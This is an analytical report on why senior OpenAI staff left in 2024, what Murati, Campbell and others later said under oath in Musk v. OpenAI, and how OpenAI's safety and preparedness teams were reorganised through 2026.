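| Schulman | Anthropic, then chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Murati | Founded Thinking Machines Lab | Its chief executive |
| McGrew | A break, then co-founded the start-up Arda | Arda |
| Zoph | Thinking Machines Lab; OpenAI again from January to June 2026 | Vice president of research at Google DeepMind |
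| Weng | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI, since July 2026 |

Zoph's second stay at OpenAI lasted five months. He left on 19 June, and neither he nor the company gave a public reason, according to WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026). In August he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind, Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat reported for Reuters in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). He had started his career with six years at Google Brain, which later merged into DeepMind.

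McGrew moved furthest from the AI laboratories. His start-up, Arda, applies AI to manufacturing, and PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing* cited a Wall Street Journal report that it was raising $70 million at a $700 million valuation. Murati's company, despite its losses, was in talks with investors to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Schulman still discusses the subjects he worked on at OpenAI, and in September 2026 he was a guest on a podcast episode about how close AI is to improving itself (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

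### Moves as evidence of motive

Four of the five went on to found or help run companies that build AI models, and McGrew's company applies AI to factories. Since all five stayed in the industry, they probably did not think building powerful AI was too dangerous to continue, but they may have objected to how OpenAI was doing it. Anthropic's founders, for example, believed that advanced AI could be very dangerous and set up a laboratory to build it more carefully.

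Researchers also move between laboratories for money, computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical ideas, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Some researchers also fear that AI will soon do more of their work, so they want to earn as much as possible while their skills are scarce. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures from Murati's company "have more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Money probably mattered less in 2024, because most of this evidence is from 2026, when companies were bidding harder for researchers.

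Exhaustion is another possible reason for the departures. The day after the September 2024 exits, Hetzner (2024) reported that Altman had described running OpenAI teams as relentless and all-consuming. When Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, she said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before. If a senior job at a smaller laboratory can wear someone out, so can one at OpenAI. It was therefore reasonable to suspect burnout when Murati resigned, though her spokesperson denied it.

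A move to Anthropic is better evidence of concern about safety than a move to a new company, because Anthropic's founders presented it as the more careful laboratory. Leike, Schulman and Markov, at least three of the ten leavers Goldman named, went there. But Anthropic was attracting all kinds of staff. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one, so the moves were not only a reaction to events at OpenAI.

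The ten also differed in what they said afterwards. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products, though he admitted that he couldn't speak to every case. Leike's complaint about safety culture fits that account. Markov and Wu fit it less closely, because Markov later accused Altman of dishonesty, and Wu told Vox that profit had taken over the nonprofit's mission. Schulman and Sutskever did not complain about safety in their farewells. It is fair to say that Leike left over safety, but that description is too simple for most of the others. Some left because of who controlled the company, which affects safety but is a separate complaint.

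Murati's concern, as far as she has voiced one, was also about control. In June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months, she argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). She said this almost two years after resigning, as the head of a competitor, so it is weak evidence of why she left.

Among the AGI Readiness staff, Brundage, Ngo and Adler went into independent work, and Campbell took a break. None of the four announced a job at another company that builds frontier models. They gave up more than the executives did, since an independent researcher usually earns far less than a laboratory employee and can't see unreleased models. People rarely accept such a loss for a reason they don't hold, so the choice makes their stated reasons, mostly independence and the freedom to publish, more believable. It doesn't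 show that they were alarmed by what they had seen inside OpenAI, because someone who thought the company was doing a reasonable job but that the world needed outside experts would have made the same choice.

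## What came out later, under oath and in interviews

People who held back in their farewell notes should be franker under oath, or once their ties to the company have loosened. Two of the nine people who left OpenAI in late 2024, Murati and Campbell, gave sworn evidence in the trial of Musk v. OpenAI in the spring of 2026. Ngo, Adler and Brundage have said more in their own writing, in interviews and in a court filing. Schulman, McGrew, Zoph and Weng have said nothing comparable.

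Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets given for a charitable purpose. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and its investor Microsoft risked having to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to hurt a competitor, since Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued.

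### What the judge kept out

Musk's side had hired Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had compared the AGI race to a race toward a cliff, as an expert witness. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected much of OpenAI's attempt to exclude him but barred his opinion on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. On 30 April Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, produced a slide that mentioned the risk without putting a number on it. She barred the slide too, Piedmont Exedra reported. When Molo protested that the risk was real, she replied that it was ironic for his client to be developing the same technology.

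The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," but said a federal court might hold such a trial one day (Fortune, 2026). Musk's team asked again on the day Altman testified, and she warned them about contempt of court (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning a mission that included safety, so lawyers could still ask whether the company had followed its own safety rules. The jury heard about particular models and whether OpenAI had reviewed them. It heard much less about whether such reviews would be enough for AGI, the doubt Brundage and Campbell had raised when they left.

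### Murati and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel, reviews models before release, but only those that someone sends to it. In a video deposition played in court on 6 May, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the panel. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she said no.

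Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, described this as testimony that Altman lied. That is the most natural reading, but Murati established only that the statement was false as far as she knew. Altman may have misunderstood a lawyer or presented a casual remark as a ruling.

If a chief executive can bypass the safety panel by misreporting legal advice, whether deliberately or by mistake, the panel's authority depends on someone checking the claim. As chief technology officer, Murati could ask Kwon directly. A junior engineer who heard the same thing from Altman would probably have believed him without checking.

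*The New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The conversation therefore took place in the months before the board fired Altman in November 2023, a year before the AGI Readiness team closed.

Musk's lawyers went further than Murati's account supports. Molo asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But if GPT-4 Turbo is the model Murati was describing, the review did take place, because she insisted on it. Schizer's opinion is therefore useful mainly for judging the false statement.

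### "Completely management related"

Murati testified that by the fall of 2023 Altman had not always been candid with her, that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and that he had set executives against one another, as Harrison Dupré reported. She complained that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and that in 2023 she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said her criticism was "completely management related".

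That phrase limits what her evidence can show about readiness for AGI. She described a boss who made a hard job harder, and did not testify that OpenAI's models were dangerous or that its safety research was poor. But management and safety are hard to separate at a company that relies on internal review, which works only if senior people give each other accurate information about it. Murati may have seen the safety panel episode as one more example of Altman's habits, and an outsider can reasonably see it as a weakness in the safeguards.

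Murati had been making similar complaints for years. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022 in which she listed her objections to Altman's management, apparently for him to read. She wrote that constant panic was producing "chaos and churn", and that the company tried to do everything fast because priorities kept changing under pressure. She also wrote that OpenAI's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and that in Altman's view it didn't matter how the company got there.

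Two years later, her farewell note thanked Altman and Brockman for trusting her to lead the technical organization. She may have meant it, since people can be grateful to a boss who exasperates them, but her note gave no hint that the document existed. McGrew and Zoph also thanked their leaders that day. Their thanks are no more informative than hers, though nobody has produced a similar document from either.

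Murati also turned out to have played a larger part in the firing than she had let on. In 2024 she denied, through a lawyer, approaching the directors to get Altman fired. Helen Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the board had been a significant factor in its decision. Field also cited accounts that Murati had passed screenshots and other material to Ilya Sutskever, who put together a 52-page memo for the directors. This is compatible with the wording of her denial, since she could have supplied damaging evidence without asking for Altman's dismissal, but the denial gave the impression that she had been less involved.

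Toner was sharply critical of Murati. She testified that once Altman was out, Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much she had contributed to his removal, and waited to see which way the wind would blow when "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner lost her board seat because the firing failed, so she has some reason to blame Murati, but messages shown at the trial support part of Toner's account. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours that weekend about whether he could return, and by Monday she was telling a Microsoft executive that they were close to getting the board to resign.

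According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies*, which cites Forbes, Murati also said that the behavior that worried her continued after Altman returned. She said he still delayed important decisions and told colleagues different things, creating a "very difficult and chaotic environment". She resigned about ten months after his return. Her spokesperson denied at the time that management problems contributed to her departure. The reports of her testimony do not include a reason for leaving, so the denial may still be true in some narrow sense, but it is much less believable than it was in 2024.

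### Campbell in court

Campbell testified as a witness for Musk on Thursday 7 May, the eighth day of the trial. She told the jury that when she arrived in 2021, OpenAI was very focused on research and people there commonly talked about AGI and safety, but that it had become "more like a product-focused organization". She repeated from her farewell that she had found no place in the company for the work she wanted to do, and added that the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work.

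*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her saying that about half of her team left OpenAI rather than take another job there. Her farewell had left this out. Nobody has published the team's size, so half could mean three people or a dozen. But OpenAI's offer of other jobs evidently did not keep the group's expertise in the company.

She also testified that after Altman's return she had worried about the new directors, who lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. This probably explains part of what she meant when she wrote vaguely in her farewell that the shifts of the past year had unsettled her, since the directors had changed in November 2023, almost exactly a year earlier. Her teammate Brundage, writing within weeks of her, had called recent additions to the board steps in the right direction.

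TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that Campbell also gave an example of a safeguard that failed. Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

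Kokotajlo had complained publicly in 2024 about an untested release through Bing, which Microsoft denied. Campbell, another former employee, later gave sworn testimony about it. Because the episode was already public, confidentiality would not have prevented her from mentioning it in her November 2024 farewell, but she gave no examples there. She may have thought that a goodbye to friends was the wrong place for one.

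Some coverage combined the India release with Murati's story. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported testimony by Tasha McCauley, another director who left in 2023, that Altman wrongly said the lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review before a launch in India. The other accounts describe two separate events. A model was released to the public in India without the review, and Altman said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, but Murati arranged one anyway. Both happened before the AGI Readiness team had done most of its work, so neither can be what changed in Campbell's last year at the company.

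### What OpenAI's lawyers got from her

During cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell about money. TechCrunch reported that she accepted building AGI would probably take significant funding, but said that creating a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organization she had joined. In Piedmont Exedra's account, she agreed that commercial AI products need enormous computing power, which was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

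These answers are consistent if the mission is more than building AGI, as Campbell had reminded her colleagues when she left. Building AGI takes tens of billions of dollars, but an organization could in principle help AGI go well for far less by doing research, advising governments or testing other companies' models. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that nobody listens to a laboratory without a leading model. Brundage had made a related argument in his farewell, urging safety-minded people to work on OpenAI's products because each launch influences norms.

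The lawyers also got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this a "speculative opinion". It was a good point against Musk, who presented himself as the defender of the safety mission. It has less force on the question of readiness, because a company can be better prepared than a competitor and still not be prepared enough.

Asked about the 2023 letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, she said she had signed it because she feared OpenAI would otherwise collapse and its staff would move to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever gave the court a similar reason for signing. He had written that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", but signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.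 Murati's name came first on the letter, although she had complained about Altman to the board.

For at least these three people, signing the letter was a choice between two bad outcomes, although it had looked like a vote of confidence by nearly the whole staff. Brundage, another early signatory, has not given a similar reason, but we can no longer infer much from his signature about what he thought of Altman.

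### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo first asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reported that he said he typically told the truth but had occasionally lied. Asked about the people who had called him deceptive, he said, "I have heard people say that." Molo had a long list of them, including seven former OpenAI officials, according to DW.

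Altman said he doubted that a lack of candor was the board's full reason for firing him, and pointed out that the directors had asked him the next morning to come back. He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". Press accounts of his testimony report general denials of dishonesty but no specific reply to Murati's story about the legal advice.

His answer to the charge that OpenAI had abandoned its mission was stronger. He argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He said OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in investment, and that he didn't think anything else he could have done would have put much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit. If AGI is coming whatever OpenAI does, a charity with that much money can do a great deal to prepare for it. But readiness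 also requires reviewing models before they are released, and in the India case the company that skipped the review was the one supplying the money.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have ruled differently, but she agreed and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue after learning of the conduct he objected to, and the jurors found that he had known about it for longer, Michigan Public reported. One of his lawyers said he would appeal.

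OpenAI won, but the jury did not decide whether it had betrayed its mission. No court has found that OpenAI took safety seriously enough, or that Altman was truthful about the safety panel. Even a verdict for Musk would have concerned a charity's assets rather than the company's preparations for AGI.

### What the New Yorker added

In early April 2026, about three weeks before the trial began, *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had seen memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Much of the article in *The New Yorker* deals with Altman's character, but several passages concern the people who left in 2024.

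OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put the real figure at between 1% and 2% of the company's total. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it was keeping the better hardware for profitable work. The blogger thezvi reprinted the passage about the team's computing power in *OpenAI #16*.

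The shortfall may have been a little smaller than it looks, because the two percentages have different bases. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in 2023, spread over four years, and its total was growing fast. If that total had tripled by the time the four people made their estimate, 2% of it would equal 6% of the 2023 amount. That is still less than a third of the promise, though the team also lasted less than a quarter of the four years.

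Leike took the problem to Murati, according to Farrow and Marantz, and she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is right, it helps explain her testimony. Her quarrel with Altman was over how he ran the company, and she does not seem to have fought him on behalf of the safety teams. She had also reportedly refused them more time to test GPT-4o. But she made sure that GPT-4 Turbo went through its review, so she apparently insisted on the company's existing procedures and was less willing to give safety researchers more than those required.

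Sutskever's is the clearest case of a warm farewell that hid a serious doubt. In May 2024 he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. The magazine reported that he had concluded the previous year that Altman's behavior "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". He might have changed his mind in between, but his mutual non-disparagement agreement probably did more to shape the note.

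Farrow and Marantz also found that OpenAI had released no full report of the outside investigation that followed Altman's return, and many current and former employees told them they were shocked by how little the company disclosed. The investigation took place during the twelve months that Ngo said had left him with unanswered questions. One of those questions may have been about the investigation, but he has not confirmed this.

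Another passage describes a call that Josh Kushner, an investor close to Altman, made to Murati when she was building her own company. He praised her leadership, then said he was "concerned about" her reputation and that former colleagues saw her as an enemy. The reporters thought this sounded like a veiled threat. Kushner's representative said the account lacked full context, and Altman said he had not known about the call. If it happened as they describe, a departing executive had reasons to be polite beyond the terms of any contract.

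### The twelve former employees

In April 2025, a year before the trial, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept a friend-of-the-court brief, a filing from people who are not parties to a case but think they can help the judge. The signers included Adler, Campbell, Ngo, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Markov and Wu, but not Brundage or any of the five executives and research leaders.

They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had relied on it to recruit people like them, so removing it would break a promise to the staff as well as to the public. Three of those who signed had worked on AGI Readiness. Their signatures are better evidence of what they thought of the restructuring than their silence about it when they left, although the press had been reporting the plan since September 2024.

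The following month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. State officials were also scrutinizing the plan, so the decision can't be attributed to the brief alone. The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit with a 26% stake, and all but one of its directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to the New Yorker passages that thezvi reprinted. The nonprofit's directors can still overrule the company in principle, but they would mostly be overruling decisions they had a part in as members of its board.

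### Ngo and Adler since then

Ngo later said he left largely because he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, not because of its safety policies. His account agrees with the sworn evidence of Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, who all complained about Altman's honesty. It is unclear how independent his view was of theirs, since the press covered the dispute widely while he was still at the company. He does not appear to have published a list of his unanswered questions or said which of them OpenAI has since answered.

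Adler has become more specific over time. In January 2025 he criticized the race between laboratories but made no complaint about OpenAI in particular. In a Cognitive Revolution interview that spring, he said he saw no good answers for what a company should do when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, which is about as concrete a description of a gap in readiness as any of the four has given. If a test showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to decide whether to stop training, lock up the model or tell the government. In Adler's view, nobody had properly settled that in advance.

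Adler went further in an October 2025 essay for The New York Times. Altman had announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions, including those on erotica for adults, saying it had reduced the serious risks to users' mental health. Adler, who had once led product safety at the company, replied that the public should not take this on trust and that OpenAI should publish its evidence. His bluntest criticism of OpenAI therefore concerned a specific claim about ChatGPT and mostly did not address the company's preparations for AGI, although he had last worked there on AGI readiness.

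### Brundage and the gaps he never listed

Brundage also became more critical of OpenAI after he left. In March 2025 the company published an account of its approach to safety that treated its cautious release of the language model GPT-2, in 2019, as a product of older thinking. Brundage, who had worked on that release, accused OpenAI on X of rewriting the history. He saw the staged release as an early case of the gradual approach that the company now recommended. He worried that OpenAI was setting a standard by which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on their concerns, which he thought was a very dangerous way to treat advanced AI.

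He had written nothing this critical in October 2024, when he said he was excited by OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture. The company's attitude may have changed over the next five months, or he may have felt freer to object. He could hardly have made this criticism earlier, though, because it concerned a document that OpenAI had just published.

In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of the companies building the most advanced AI. It develops standards for audits but does not plan to carry them out. Brundage said AI companies were working out safety norms on their own, and nobody was forcing them to bring in outside experts. Outside auditors would need to see more than a company publishes, including its internal models and records.

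An auditor could have caught the India release by comparing a list of every place where a partner had put an OpenAI model into use with a list of the Deployment Safety Board's decisions. The release would have appeared only on the first list, and the auditor could have asked why without relying on an employee to speak up. By the New Yorker's account, McCauley learned about the release only because an employee took her aside after a board meeting, although Altman had briefed the directors for many hours.

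McCauley drew a conclusion close to Brundage's. She told the court it was "very suboptimal" for such decisions to come down to one chief executive, and she wanted stronger government regulation. Even with an auditor, a dishonest company could leave entries off both lists. But falsifying records for an auditor is more serious than failing to mention something, and more people would have to take part.

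Brundage does not appear to have published the gaps he described to OpenAI's executives and board. The most likely reason is confidentiality, since advice to directors is among the most confidential work an employee produces. His later work gives some idea of what worried him, but it can't stand in for the list of gaps. For example, he wants audits for every frontier company, which could reflect what he saw at OpenAI or a general belief that no company should evaluate itself. Though now two years old, the list would still be the most direct evidence of how ready OpenAI was when the team closed. Only the people who heard it can say whether the company acted on it.

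### Sworn, partisan and anonymous evidence

An oath mainly adds weight to statements of fact. A witness who invents a conversation risks prosecution for perjury, and other participants may contradict them in the same courtroom. Murati's account of the legal advice is strong evidence because Kwon and Altman were both in a position to dispute it. An oath adds much less weight to opinions, such as Campbell's on whether OpenAI had become too interested in products, because a mistaken opinion is not perjury.

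Trial testimony is also selective. Musk's lawyers chose witnesses who would help him, so they would not have called a former employee who thought OpenAI's safety work was excellent. OpenAI's lawyers could ask Campbell about xAI and funding, but questions that helped neither side went unasked. For example, neither side had much reason to ask her what the AGI Readiness team had told the board, and doing so would have been difficult after the judge's ruling.

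Testimony in such a case is usually most reliable when a witness concedes something against the side that called them. Campbell had no motive to flatter OpenAI when she rated it above xAI. Murati runs a rival company and would gain if OpenAI suffered, yet she swore that she had wanted Altman to stay. Toner's criticism of Murati is a further example, since it weakened another witness Musk's lawyers were relying on.

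The twelve former employees were openly partisan, and nobody cross-examined them on their brief. But they signed their names, and several had already given up money or good relations with the company. Twelve signatures are less independent evidence than they may seem, because the same small circle of people appears in the brief, the press and the trial. Jacob Hilton, who told *The New Yorker* that the company had "completely ignored" the breach in India, also signed the brief.

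Anonymous sources need the most care. Readers can't tell what the four people who described Superalignment's computing power had to gain, and no one can ask them follow-up questions. Four sources are better than one only if each knew the figure separately. If they all saw the same spreadsheet or heard the number from the same colleague, their agreement would only confirm that the number was circulating. The figure does fit the complaint Leike made under his own name in 2024, and makes it more precise.

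| | What they said on leaving | What they left out | What is known now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Wanted time for her own exploration; thanked Altman and Brockman | Years of complaints about Altman's management | Swore that Altman gave her false information about a safety review, and that she still wanted him as chief executive |
| Schulman | Wanted to focus on alignment; not leaving for lack of support | Any view of OpenAI's leaders beyond their support for his field | Unconfirmed press report that internal conflict and a drift from the mission frustrated him |
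| McGrew | Time for a break; confident OpenAI would reach AGI | Any view on safety | Nothing new about his reasons |
| Zoph | A personal decision about his career | A fierce conflict over computing power for o1, which a colleague described | Returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and left again in June |
| Weng | Ready for something new; highly confident in her team | Any view on whether its safeguards would suffice for AGI | Returned to OpenAI in July 2026 |
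| Brundage | No laboratory is ready for AGI; wanted independence | The gaps he described to the executives and board | Has accused OpenAI of rewriting its safety history; promotes outside audits; the gaps remain unpublished |
| Ngo | Unanswered questions about the past year; less trust that his work would do good | Which events he meant, and whom he distrusted | Found the leadership untrustworthy; did not leave over safety policies; signed the 2025 brief |
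| Campbell | Unsettled by the year's shifts; current safety approach may not suffice | Any example of a safeguard that failed | Swore to the unreviewed release in India, a turn toward products and the loss of half her team; rated OpenAI above xAI; signed the brief |
| Adler | The AGI race is a very risky gamble | Any complaint about OpenAI in particular | Says dangerous-capability tests fall short, with no good plan for a model that fails; has asked OpenAI to prove its safety claims; signed the brief |

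## What became of the team's work

Brundage had written that his economists would go to Ronnie Chatterji, some projects to Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team, and the rest of his staff to other teams. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment less than a year and a half later. Tracing the work after that means looking at who held the remaining safety jobs and what rules the company wrote for itself.

The economists kept a team and a senior manager, although Tom Cunningham's complaint about advocacy suggests they may have lost some freedom to publish unwelcome findings. The staff who joined other teams are the hardest to trace because Brundage did not name the teams. According to Campbell's sworn account, about half of her colleagues left the company instead.

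### The Mission Alignment team

Altman announced Achiam's new job on the day Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned. Early in 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

The Mission Alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not to do alignment research, but its name confused reporters. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo guessed the same. Their readers would conclude that OpenAI had twice closed its research on controlling superhuman systems, but the company still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, five months after Mission Alignment ended. The team was closer to a successor to AGI Readiness, since Brundage had worked with Achiam on handing projects over.

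Brundage did not list those projects, so outsiders cannot check whether they continued. The team's seven people could advise and persuade, but they could not examine every launch at a company that already had 1,700 employees in 2024. Because no product stops working and no rule lapses when a group like this closes, a company can close one easily, and outsiders have difficulty telling what was lost.

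Achiam told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly nine years. According to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, he said that no single incident had prompted the decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major laboratory. Brundage had made much the same choice 21 months earlier. Achiam was the only person Brundage had named as taking over his team's projects.

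### Safety Systems after Weng

Johannes Heidecke ran Safety Systems from late 2024 until July 2026. Zeff, who broke the news of his departure in WIRED, saw a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, whose job would grow to cover both research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. The Next Web described Glaese's title as newly created, but Weng had been vice president of research and safety when she left in 2024.

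Chen wrote that OpenAI was training new models much more often than before, which had sharply reduced the time between releases. He concluded that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In 2024 the claims about hurried launches came mostly from unnamed sources, and OpenAI disputed them. Chen, by contrast, was a senior executive writing to his own staff, who would have known if he was wrong about the release schedule. His memo does not establish that testing got worse, because a company can automate tests and run as many of them in fewer days.

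Two other people with safety or ethics jobs left that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and in August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described these exits as part of a wider change of leadership before OpenAI's expected stock market listing. The company's chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left during that change. Because many executives left, for many reasons, the safety departures alone are weak evidence of a dispute over safety.

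### Preparedness, spread out twice

The Preparedness team, which measured catastrophic risks, changed leaders more often. After OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry to another job in July 2024, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. In April 2025 Obsolete reported on a LinkedIn post in which Candela announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry's removal had been particularly alarming, because by then he was the only person in a safety job "who was empowered at all".

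OpenAI did not name a new head. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that Agarwal chaired, handled all of the governance. The group's chair would change every year.

Eight months later OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness. Altman warned that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). Scandinaro wrote of risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was a lot of work to do and little time to do it.

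He held the job for about five months. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the report. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). An update to the article called Jain the head of safety and noted that the Financial Times had described the same arrangement, so the dispute is over whether to call it a team.

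Nobody seems to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on the consequences of AI that improves itself. The main question is who combines the separate groups' findings. Suppose the biology group finds that a model could explain how to make a dangerous pathogen except for one detail stored on a laboratory's private server, and the cybersecurity group finds that the same model can break into some private servers. Each group might reasonably rate the model below its own limit, and only somebody who reads both results would see the danger. At OpenAI that person is now presumably Jain, who must do this alongside the rest of the company's safety work.

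OpenAI spread out the preparedness work in early 2025, hired one person, Scandinaro, to lead it a year later, and divided it again within six months. Hiring a single leader suggests the company had no settled view that spreading the work out was better.

### The case for spreading safety work

Altman and Brockman gave an early version of OpenAI's argument in May 2024, when they answered Jan Leike's complaint about shiny products. "There's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI," they wrote, and they thought empirical understanding could help (quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*). On this view, people learn how to make AI safe mainly by working on real systems, so safety researchers should work closely with those systems.

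Chen made the practical case in 2026, telling WIRED that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate team often sees a model only when it is nearly finished. Fixing a serious flaw found two weeks before launch means delaying everyone, and the team has to argue for the delay. A safety researcher who helps plan the training can prevent the flaw months earlier without having that argument. The Next Web added that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them.

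The objection is that a researcher who reports to the person responsible for building the model has less power to stop it. Being close to the engineers helps when everybody agrees there is a problem to fix, but independence matters when the head of research thinks the model is good enough and the safety staff do not, as reportedly happened with o1.

Brundage would have accepted part of OpenAI's case. He wanted safety-minded people throughout the company and thought outsiders could often do policy research better, but he also wrote that OpenAI needed some people inside "pushing for good policy stances". His own team's work was hard to divide among other teams. The people who know a model are the natural ones to test it for biological risk, but no product or research team in particular is responsible for whether the whole company is ready for what it will build in two years. Dividing up the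 people who worked on that question is therefore more likely to end the work than to spread it through the company.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, can remain in effect after the people who wrote it leave. OpenAI first published it in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025, a few hours after Obsolete asked about Candela. The revised framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

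Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. This is clearer than an informal arrangement, in which a chief executive could say that the lawyers had excused a model from review. But the advisers work for the leaders they advise, and OpenAI did not publish their names. A former employee told Obsolete that even people inside the company struggled to find out what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises and who was responsible for them.

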